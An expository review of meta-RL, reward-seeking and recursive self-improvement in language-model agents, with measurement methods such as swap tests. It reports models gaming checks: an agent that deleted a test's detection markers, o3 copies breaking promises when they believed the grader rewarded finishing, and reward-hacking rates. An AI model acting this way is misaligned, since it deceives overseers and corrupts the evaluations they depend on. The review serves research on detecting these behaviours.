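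Deleting the numerical reward from these systems' input would not hide whether an attempt succeeded. A LaMer trial continues only after a failure, so a second attempt implies that the first one failed. In MAGE, the prompt for reflecting on a household task includes a statement that the model did not complete it. A proper ablation would keep the trained weights and the record of each attempt, give the model true, false or no information about whether it succeeded, and continue the trial regardless of the outcome. If false information made the next attempt worse than no information did, that would show that the model uses its reward.

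Even a positive result would establish only the first two claims, that the system learns from reward it sees and that an outer loop improves this learning. The weights of both LaMer and MAGE stay fixed after training. A reflection can improve the next attempt at a task, but it does not change how the model writes reflections on the next task.

### When a model writes its own training data

SEAL, a model from Zweiger and colleagues, writes its own training material and changes its own weights. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies it among systems that produce their own updates.

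Kwon's prompts include rewards, but SEAL doesn't need to see its test score. The outer algorithm rewards it for lessons that raise that score. If SEAL's prompt listed earlier lessons and their scores, it could try to learn within a session what makes a good lesson. Kwon's results are a reason to test such a system with false scores before crediting any improvement to the true ones.

SEAL controls the content of its lessons, but people fixed the rest of the loop. They chose the method that turns a lesson into new weights (gradient descent), the test that scores the result, and the algorithm that reinforces successful lessons. All three stay the same as SEAL improves. Zhou and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as a process in which a system modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated system to make more. During SEAL's training, the updates from its own lessons were temporary,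 and only the changes made by the reinforcement algorithm lasted.

The improvement in SEAL's lessons is therefore evidence for the second claim, not for improver gain. Researchers could test for improver gain by letting SEAL keep the changes from its own lessons, then having the earlier and later versions each write lessons for identical copies of a third model.

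## Whether a reward-fed learner comes to pursue reward

A network that stays with a lever after a reward and switches after a failure behaves as if reward were its goal. But in training, reward often occurs together with other cues, such as a lamp over the right lever or a certain pattern on the screen. A network that follows one of these cues gets the same score, so the outer loop, which selects by score, does not favor either kind of network. The two behave differently only when the cue and the reward no longer occur together.

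### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good weights. Learned optimisation, which the paper also calls mesa-optimisation, occurs when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. Such a model's objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, rather than one that someone wrote down.

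Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent whose objective is to reach doors and an agent whose objective is to reach red things do equally well in training. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, the second agent may skillfully navigate to those objects instead. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the problem of making the model's own objective match the training objective. Making the training objective match what the programmers want is a separate problem, outer alignment.

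In meta-RL, the outer loop is the training optimiser and its objective is J(θ), the average total reward. The network that learns in its memory may be a learned optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues cite RL² as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms. But their definition of an optimiser depends on whether the system searches internally. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do it. A network that follows the stay-or-switch rule doesn't search either, because it only needs to remember one result. A network that estimates every lever's payout and picks the largest carries out a small search. Since both networks could make the same choices, researchers would have to look inside to tell which kind they had trained.

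Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that inner learners should be common. It lists four conditions for one to emerge: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with past actions, a memory, and a distribution of tasks. Most reinforcement learning setups meet these conditions, because even a single maze with random starting positions provides a distribution of tasks. The post also suggests that larger networks of this kind may learn to plan, since the Bayes-optimal policy depends on which action is best in each possible world. It acknowledges that a network might instead learn shortcuts to the same answer.

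People who regard these networks as policies that only condition on their history may reject the word "optimiser". The question about goals still applies, because even a stay-or-switch rule responds to some signal, and that signal may be the wrong one.

### Bandits with a hidden reward

Conjecture's first condition requires only observations that correlate with reward. Jan Leike's *What is inner alignment?* describes what can go wrong when a learner has only such observations. In Leike's version of the lever problem, a pull returns a list of numbers o instead of a reward. The true reward is r = f(o) for some fixed function f, and only the outer loop receives this reward. To do well, the network has to learn an approximation of f and store it in its weights. After training, it can judge which levers are good only by that approximation.

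Suppose a network gets ten pulls on two levers, and each pull returns two numbers, the first of which is the true reward. In training, the good lever always returns (1, 1) and the bad one (0, 0), so the network can follow either number and average 9.5. It then gets a new pair, in which one lever returns (1, 0) and the other returns (0, 1). If it follows the first number, it still averages 9.5. If it follows the second, it still learns perfectly which lever raises that number, but that lever gives no true reward, so it averages 0.5, like a learner with a reversed reward input. A network that learned nothing would average 5.

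Koch, Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in 2021, in an experiment that Leike considers the best example he has seen. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in mazes, then offered it a choice between a red gem and a yellow star. The agent consistently chose the star. Leike grants that it could hardly be expected to know which way to generalise.

Giving the network its true reward as an input would only partly help. In the training tasks above, this input would always equal both of the other numbers, so the network might still follow the second one. Training would force it to use the reward input only if the signals differed in some tasks.

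Leike's remedy is to retrain the network on the new tasks, with a reward function that people trust on those tasks. Someone must first notice that the tasks have changed, and where mistakes could do serious harm, the network must avoid dangerous actions until the retraining is done. The network may also cause the tasks to change. Leike imagines a program that plays board games with people and is so rude that it ends up with different users, who prefer other games whose winning conditions it misunderstands.

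### Turner and Gwern

In these examples the learner pursues something other than reward. There is a more general argument for expecting this, which the AI safety researcher Alex Turner made in 2022. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, an agent's weights change in proportion to

r × ∇log π(a | s),

where ∇log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The reward r sets the size and sign of the change. It doesn't have to appear anywhere in the network's input, and the network doesn't need any concept of it. Turner concludes that reward shapes a policy without thereby becoming its goal. If an agent gets reward for putting away trash, training strengthens whatever computations led it to put away trash. A clever agent with that goal might even refuse to press a button that gave it unlimited reward, because it could foresee that pressing the button would reinforce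 button-pressing and leave the trash where it was.

In reply, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed to meta-RL. A recurrent network trained on levers receives its reward as an input and has to use it to choose well in each new episode. Such a network can therefore learn to maximise reward within an episode, even if the algorithm that trained it has no such aim. If another input showed which lever gave reward, the network would learn to use that too, and could change its choice without having to fail first.

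Gwern also doubts that the outer loop will always be able to correct the inner learner, since the outer loop may be too slow or may have stopped running. For example, evolution shaped human brains but can't change what a person wants within a lifetime, and people may have changed the conditions under which evolution works before evolution could change what they want.

Turner's argument and Gwern's reply are largely compatible. Turner shows that training on reward doesn't by itself make a policy pursue reward, and Gwern shows that some policies will act as if they did. Which case applies depends on the task. An agent needs its reward as information when it faces levers with hidden payouts, but not when it can already see everything it needs. Wang's eleven-lever task illustrates Gwern's point. The network first pulled a lever that paid almost nothing in order to find the one that paid 5, as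 an agent planning to maximise its total reward would.

Even that network may not be pursuing reward in the sense that worries people. Suppose that, after training, someone adds a lever that gives no reward but makes the reward input read 50. If the network always prefers the highest reading, it will keep pulling this lever once it finds it, and because its weights are frozen, nothing will correct the mistake. But the network never received a reading of 50 in training, so training didn't determine how it would respond. It might treat the number as a very large reward, or as a clue to something else, or behave erratically. We can't predict which from Turner's argument or Gwern's, so someone would have to run the experiment.

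### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models raise the question in another form, because they have learned a good deal about how developers train them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to change this belief and see whether the behaviour changed too.

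They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but models sometimes recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. The team instead fine-tuned the models on invented news articles, academic papers and memos, about 4,600 for each party whose preferences they described. They made two copies of each model. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and a company leadership that wants ordinary loops. The second copy's documents had the preferences the other way round. The measure is then

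grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over its developer's. Other versions replaced the developer with the community of users or a fictional EU law, and the preference concerned quotation marks or error handling.

The test needs an opposing party because, without one, a model that begins to do what the grader rewards may have inferred that its users want the same thing. In a preliminary test with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and started using comprehensions.

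To check the method, the team trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the test identified the right party every time. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a different version of the model to cheat on its tests. That version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

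The main experiment used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to increase capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early copies to the late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the tendency to side with one over the other changed little during training.

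Preferences about loops are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
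|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. They made it honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents also described a leadership that wanted the opposite. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports the same pattern in a test where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

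This is good evidence that the late copy's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the increase is weaker, because it comes from one run and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The late copy might also act more readily on whatever it learns from documents, which would magnify a preference it already had. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, written during a training course, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for one failed replication to show why.

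The test also can't show why a model sides with its grader. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to its weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that they pose different risks. A model with any of these motivations might behave well when it expects a grader and badly otherwise.

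### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore why a habit of thinking about the grader might spread during training. The post divides a model's attempts at each task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on a local habit, such as a trick that works in one game. In the toy model, reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as attempts that include it score higher. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice in one environment can carry over to others.

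Suppose that training consists of 1,000 attempts and the model reasons about reward in 5% of them. If this skill carries over completely between environments, it gets 50 attempts' worth of practice however many environments there are. Habits specific to one environment don't carry over, so the remaining 950 attempts are divided among them. With two environments, each habit gets 475 attempts and will probably dominate. With 100 environments, each habit gets fewer than ten, about a fifth of the practice that reasoning about reward gets. In the post's simulations, a large enough variety of environments could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start.

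The result assumes that reasoning about reward improves scores on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the direct skills do. The post says these assumptions may be unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. So varied tasks should favour general skills of every kind, and a model that is good at the tasks may gain little from thinking about its grader.

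In December 2026 Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they verified it on several training pipelines and models. The o3 results fit the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that variety favours reward-seeking, but they don't test it, because they compare earlier and later stages of one run rather than runs with more and less variety.

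Kirsch's transformers similarly learned a general procedure only when trained on many tasks. The task variety that makes a network a better learner may therefore also make it more likely to attend to whatever determines its score.

### Seeing a reward and believing in a grader

In the o3 experiments, the documents changed the model's beliefs about a grader, and those beliefs affected the programs it wrote even though it saw no reward. A lever network, by contrast, receives a number after every pull and responds to it, but has no concept of a grader. Reversing the number changes the network's next choice, but not through any belief about who assigns the number.

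Language models can therefore respond differently to scores in their prompts and to their own estimates of what is rewarded. Most of the models that Kwon and colleagues tested made little use of the true scores in their prompts, while the late copy of o3 changed its behaviour greatly because of a score it only imagined. The o3 case is closer to Leike's hidden-reward bandit, because training gave the model an internal estimate of what its grader rewards, and Højmark's documents altered that estimate.

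So a system can pursue reward without receiving it as an input, and the o3 results don't show that receiving it makes this more likely. LaMer and GiGPO would make a better comparison, because both methods start from the same language model but only LaMer trains it to use feedback from earlier attempts. If the same documents moved the LaMer model further towards the grader than the GiGPO model, learning to use feedback would be a likely cause. This matters for systems that modify themselves, because one that pursues its score can raise it by interfering with the test, as some code-rewriting agents have done.

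## Agents that rewrite their own code

A language-model agent can also modify itself by changing its harness, the software around the model. The harness includes the prompts, tools, memory and rules for what to try next. It is ordinary code, so a model that can program can edit it. Typically, the agent receives its own code and its latest test results, then writes a change to the code. Another program runs the changed agent on a set of tasks, and the score helps determine whether that version is kept.

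The score has both of the roles that reward has in RL². It selects among versions from outside, and it is also an input to the improver, the part that proposes the next change. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, write an ordinary improver as

π′ = I(π, r),

where π is the agent's way of solving tasks, r is its score and I is the procedure that revises it. In their own system, the procedure also revises itself:

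(π′, I′) = I(π, I, r, g),

where g is a statement of the goal. With GPT-3.5 as its model, Gödel Agent reached 64.2% on a math test, compared with 53.4% for a system whose improver stayed fixed. But the two systems differed in other ways too, so the result doesn't show that editing I made it a better improver.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes a program that improves other programs and is then run on its own code. The program scores each new version of itself by how much that version improves solutions to other problems. Later systems mostly use a more convenient score, the agent's own performance on a benchmark.

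### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses test results in place of the proofs that the original Gödel machine required. The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent edits its own code, and the new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, so a weak agent can have strong descendants later.

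After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had started making several attempts and choosing the best. These changes also helped when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the run. The original agent then scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%.

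An agent's score can also rise without the agent getting better at the task. In a side experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop inventing the results of tools they had not run. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the test used to detect invented results.

The system relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. To test whether self-modification mattered, the team ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. The agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This shows that letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but not that a late improver is better than an early one at the same job, because the improvers in the two runs had different agents to work on.

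### The swap test

Suppose an agent scores 20. The original improver raises its score to 30 and also revises the improver. The revised improver then raises the score from 30 to 45. The final agent is much better than the first, and the second gain, 15 points, is larger than the first, 10. At least two explanations fit these numbers:

| Starting agent | Explanation A: original improver | Explanation A: revised improver | Explanation B: original improver | Explanation B: revised improver |
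|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 20 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +14 |
| Scores 30 | +15 | +15 | +11 | +15 |

Under explanation A, the two improvers are equally good, and the second agent was easier to improve, perhaps because it had just acquired a tool that made further changes easy. Under explanation B, the revised improver is 4 points better from either starting point. The run contains only the original improver's gain from 20 and the revised improver's gain from 30, and these are the same under both explanations. More rounds of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because the agent and the improver would keep changing together.

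A swap test gives both improvers the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares the successors on tasks that neither improver has used. Starting from the agent that scores 20, both improvers would add 10 points under explanation A, while under explanation B one would add 10 and the other 14. The test can also reveal that an improver is getting better when a run hides this, because each round adds less as the agent approaches the maximum score.

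The name comes from Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, who also explain why it is not enough for two starting agents to have equal scores. Both may score zero, one because of a trivial bug and the other because it lacks every relevant skill. Any improver will do better with the first. The starting agents must therefore be identical apart from the improver.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. Their system can change its training data, its harness or its weights, and a higher-level procedure revises how it chooses and makes these changes. They applied the original improver to one copy of a system and the revised improver to another, with the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2, an improver gain of 2.3 points.

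The right way to hold an improver fixed depends on where it stores what it has learned. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends comparing the improver with a version that uses an earlier copy of its weights or its memory, whichever it learns in. A related survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), recommends repeating the comparison from several starting agents, since an improver may be better with some agents and worse with others.

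### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure turned test results into an instruction about what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. People still wrote the rules for choosing which programs to modify and for testing the new versions.

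The first hyperagent was deliberately simple. Its task agent made one call to a language model, and its meta agent could run commands, edit files and read the results of earlier tests. The team ran it for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing rewards that trained the robot to walk, and in the final test they had to write rewards that trained it to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

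| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the version with a fixed meta agent, but their lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant. The zeros for paper review are misleading because the initial agent failed by answering in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from fixing the format.

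The researchers then tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving task agents in general. They moved the meta agents to a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems, and stopped them from changing themselves further. Each had 50 rounds to produce a better task agent. The evolved hyperagents raised the test score by 0.630, while the initial hyperagent had a median gain of zero. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also gained nothing.

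Chen and colleagues did not count this as a swap test because the evolved task agents had moved along with the meta agents. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* answers the objection by moving each part separately:

| Part transferred | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
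| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The first and third rows are a swap test, because both improvers start from the same initial task agent and have the same number of rounds. The comparison is good evidence of improver gain in an unfamiliar domain. But the size of the gain is hard to interpret, because the initial task agent again scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. Some of the 0.620 may come from fixing the format, which the initial meta agent usually failed to do. A fairer measure would start from an agent that already worked. The team applied an evolved meta agent to a good human-built grader, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. However, they did not give the initial meta agent the same grader to improve.

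The evolved meta agents had written code to record scores across generations and kept notes on what they had learned. In one note, an agent wrote that generation 55 reviewed papers most accurately but too harshly, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. In effect, the agents had found a better way to use their own reward history. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to such features but did not test this by removing them.

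They also tested whether improvements compound by letting evolved hyperagents and the initial one modify themselves for 200 rounds on math grading. The evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and the initial one 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The initial hyperagent largely caught up once it could edit its own meta agent, so the earlier gains seem to have given the evolved ones a head start rather than a lasting advantage. They acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

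### AIDE² and its two scores

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that do AI research. It describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a way to measure the code's performance, such as a program that trains a model and reports the model's accuracy. The agent edits the code repeatedly until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent.

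Each inner task has a public score and a hidden one. The research agent sees the public score while it works, but its grade depends on how its solutions do on hidden data:

g(a) = average over tasks of the hidden score of the solution that agent a submits.

The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. An agent therefore gains nothing by tuning its solutions too closely to the public data. Keeping the grade separate from the public score mattered in practice, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

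The starting agent, AIDE₀, was a stripped-down version of an earlier research agent. In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. It also wrote all the rewrites, using a stronger language model than the inner-loop agents used. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the production agent edited next. The improver stayed fixed, so the rise in the grade is not improver gain.

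The seven acceptances in the main run also do not prove that the agent improved. If all 99 proposals were worthless and their scores differed only by luck, the nth proposal would still have a 1 in n + 1 chance of setting a new record. Chen and colleagues calculate that these chances add up to 4.2 expected acceptances. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3. The timing of the acceptances in the main run is better evidence of improvement. Records due to luck become rarer as the best score rises, so luck alone would produce an average of only about 1.5 after the twentieth proposal, but the main run had five.

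### Results outside the loop

The best evidence that the agents improved comes from four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. They cover programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench), changes to research code (FML-Bench) and improvements to a weather-forecasting model (WeatherBench 2). Subscripts in the table show the step at which each agent appeared.

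| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks. It clearly beat the human-built agent on the programming contests, but the two were effectively tied on FML-Bench, where the standard errors were about 1 point. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. The first five rewrites produced nearly all of the improvement on three of the benchmarks, and the last two helped noticeably only on the programming contests.

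Many of the changes are familiar from earlier research. AIDE₀ always works on its best solution so far, while AIDE₈₅ uses UCB1, the hand-written method for lever problems, to divide its effort among five styles of solution. AIDE₈₅ also gives the model a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks by the end of a run. One accepted rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, changed no choices when the team replayed it on the held-out runs.

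Another change affected the test itself. The hidden scoring program for one task crashed if a single case failed, and AIDE₈₅ included a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault when it could have exploited it. But such a repair can raise an agent's grade without making it better at research, and it shows that the agent's code could influence how its work was scored.

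The team measured reward hacking on writing fast code for graphics chips, a kind of task that was not part of the run. The agents could see how fast their code ran in isolation, and the researchers then used the code to train real models. They counted a result as reward hacking if the code seemed faster in isolation but lost more than half of that speedup in real use, or crashed. The rate was 55% for AIDE₀ (21 of 38 test cases), 39% for AIDE₄₇ (15) and 32% for AIDE₈₅ (12), compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The fall from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ is substantial, but AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ differ by only three cases. The measure would also count code that failed in real use without any attempt to cheat.

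The outer loop rewarded agents whose solutions held up on hidden data, though it did not directly select for less reward hacking. AIDE₈₅'s prompts also include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. This emphasis on hidden data may have carried over to the new tasks, although the researchers did not determine which rewrites were responsible.

### The ignition test

AIDE² can speed up its own progress only if the agents it discovers run the outer loop better than the agent that discovered them. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with what they call the ignition test. AIDE₄₇ ran the outer loop in three runs, and the human-built agent ran it in three others. All six runs began with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve and lasted 50 steps.

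The runs led by AIDE₄₇ ended with an average grade of 0.780, and those led by the human-built agent with 0.782. AIDE₄₇ reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, which might mean that it improves agents faster. But there were only three runs of each, and they varied so much that the team calls the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive, because testing each proposed agent means running it on a whole set of research tasks.

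The result is consistent with no improver gain, or with a modest gain or loss. AIDE₄₇ still matched a strong human-built agent in a role for which the loop had not selected it. Both groups ended close to the 0.778 that the original run had reached, so the starting point may have left little room for a difference. The test also compares AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent, not with its ancestor AIDE₀, so AIDE₄₇ could be a much better improver than AIDE₀ and still only equal an agent that took two years to engineer.

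### A swap test in Skill∞

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) work with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when needed. One of these, the meta-skill, explains how to improve other skills. An agent follows it to improve both task-specific skills and the meta-skill itself. A meta-skill's score is the average gain of the skills it helps produce, so the loop selects meta-skills directly for how well they improve skills.

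To measure the effect, the team ran what amounts to a swap test, using both the original and the refined meta-skill to improve skills for 83 tasks. Both meta-skills started from the same basic skills, used the same language model and could try at most four new versions of each skill. Agents passed 55.9% of trials with skills improved by the original meta-skill and 60.7% with skills improved by the refined one, a difference of 4.8 points.

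The pass rate rose by 24 points on the five math tasks and 22 on the nine media tasks, but it fell slightly in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial systems. The paper describes only one run of self-improvement, and another run might produce a better or worse meta-skill. The limit of four versions doesn't guarantee equal computing costs, which the paper gives only for the refined meta-skill. At least one task that helped shape the refined meta-skill, exporting the parts of a 3D scene, also appears to be among the 83 test tasks.

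The original meta-skill accepted 83% of new skill versions that scored the same as the old one. The refined meta-skill accepts a tie only if the agent's record shows progress on the problem that the change was meant to fix, and it accepted 54% of ties. During refinement, this rule raised the meta-skill's score from 0.55 to 0.83, which is an improver gain. The agent then followed the new rule while making its next revision, which is fully recursive, but that revision only matched the previous version's score. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of compounding.

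### How often researchers run the test

Chen and colleagues searched for papers that mention recursive self-improvement, up to 17 October 2026, and found 90 that describe their own working system in those terms. Of these, 26 claim to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three of the 26 report some related comparison, and the proposed system came out ahead in 22 of them. But only four compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. The four include STOP, which had mixed results, and MetaRSI. Skill∞ appeared too late to be included.

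Of the other 19 comparisons, three use the same starting point but are not reported to have equal budgets. Seven compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The remaining nine test something else, such as a different method or a frozen evaluator.

The census also found that only 20 of the 90 studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results properly. Only 17 included a control such as shuffled feedback or random acceptance of changes, the closest equivalent here to a reward ablation. Without such a control, it is hard to know whether an improver learns from the scores it receives or just proposes sensible changes that the outer test then filters.

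These counts cover what papers report, so a missing test does not imply a failure. Some of the coding of the studies is also unreliable, because an AI system did the first pass. When it disagreed with an independent human coder, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. The errors mostly made the studies look better than they were. For example, 60% of studies in the full census are coded as having a final test on tasks that played no part in selection, compared with 45% in the sample that people checked. The counts of improver comparisons are more reliable, because an independent coder assessed every study that claimed a better improver.

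Two of the studies that used the same starting point but did not state that budgets were matched tested several successive improvers, which is necessary to test for compounding. One applied improvers from three successive rounds to the same model, and the other applied improvers from five rounds to the same agent. The census records that the later improvers did better in both studies, but not whether their advantage grew from round to round.

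## What follows for theories of recursive self-improvement

Swap tests on code-rewriting agents have found some improver gain, but nobody has established that it compounds. Theories of recursive self-improvement, several of them decades older than the tests, are mostly about compounding. They differ on whether better improvers will find further improvements faster than those improvements become harder to find.

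### From Good's machine to the learning algorithm

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything else. He wrote that someone would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century (passage reproduced on organism.earth).

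The argument supports one improved machine much better than it supports an explosion. The improved machine is a better designer, but it also must improve on a better design, and Good gave no reason why the next gain should be as large. As Zhang and colleagues recount in their work on introspection, John von Neumann already believed in the late 1940s that there was a critical level of complexity, below which machines could build only simpler machines and above which they could build more complex ones.

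Good assumed that skill at improving learners comes with general intelligence, so he needed no separate account of meta-learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky focused on the system doing the improving. His term "seed AI", from the early 2000s, means an AI designed to understand itself, modify itself and get better at doing so. He pointed out that human culture has grown faster and faster while the brains producing it stayed much the same. In a seed AI, improvements would also change the system that produces them, so he thought the history of culture was a poor guide to how fast a seed AI would improve. He expected programmers to do nearly all the work at first, with the system's own contribution mattering only once it was already fairly intelligent.

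Schmidhuber and Kirsch put the most weight on meta-learning. Kirsch argues that the core of general intelligence is a system's ability to improve itself, including its own learning algorithm. Such a system could acquire every other ability for itself instead of remaining limited by its human researchers. He describes learning as an increase in reward over time, and meta-learning as an acceleration of that increase.

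This view is most convincing if the learning algorithm is what limits progress. But even the best possible learner can extract only the information in its data, as the two-lever examples showed, and data can be hard to obtain. A system that could rewrite its learning algorithm perfectly would still need experiments, computing power and a reliable way to tell which changes had helped.

### The arithmetic of feedback

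Suppose a system improves itself in rounds, and each round's gain is g times the one before. If the first gain is 1, the total after n rounds is

1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹.

For g below 1, this total approaches 1/(1 − g) and never passes it.

| g | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | none |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 26 | none |

A system with g = 0.8 improves itself in every round, but its total gain never exceeds five times its first gain. At g = 1, it improves without limit but at a steady pace. The gains grow from one round to the next only if g is above 1.

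A swap test compares improvers from a common starting point, so it doesn't measure this g, which also depends on how much harder each round's problem is. Suppose each improver is 20% better than the last, but each round's problem is 30% harder. From a common starting point, successive improvers might add 10, 12, 14.4 and 17.3 points. Each improver's lead over the previous one grows, so a swap test would show compounding. But in the actual run, g is 1.2/1.3, or about 0.92, and the total never exceeds 13 times the first gain. Improvers can therefore compound even while the gains from the process shrink toward zero.

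g also does not determine how the pace of progress changes over calendar time. If g is 0.8 but each round takes only 0.7 times as long as the last, progress in the tenth round is more than three times as fast as in the first. Progress would then accelerate sharply until shortly before it levelled off.

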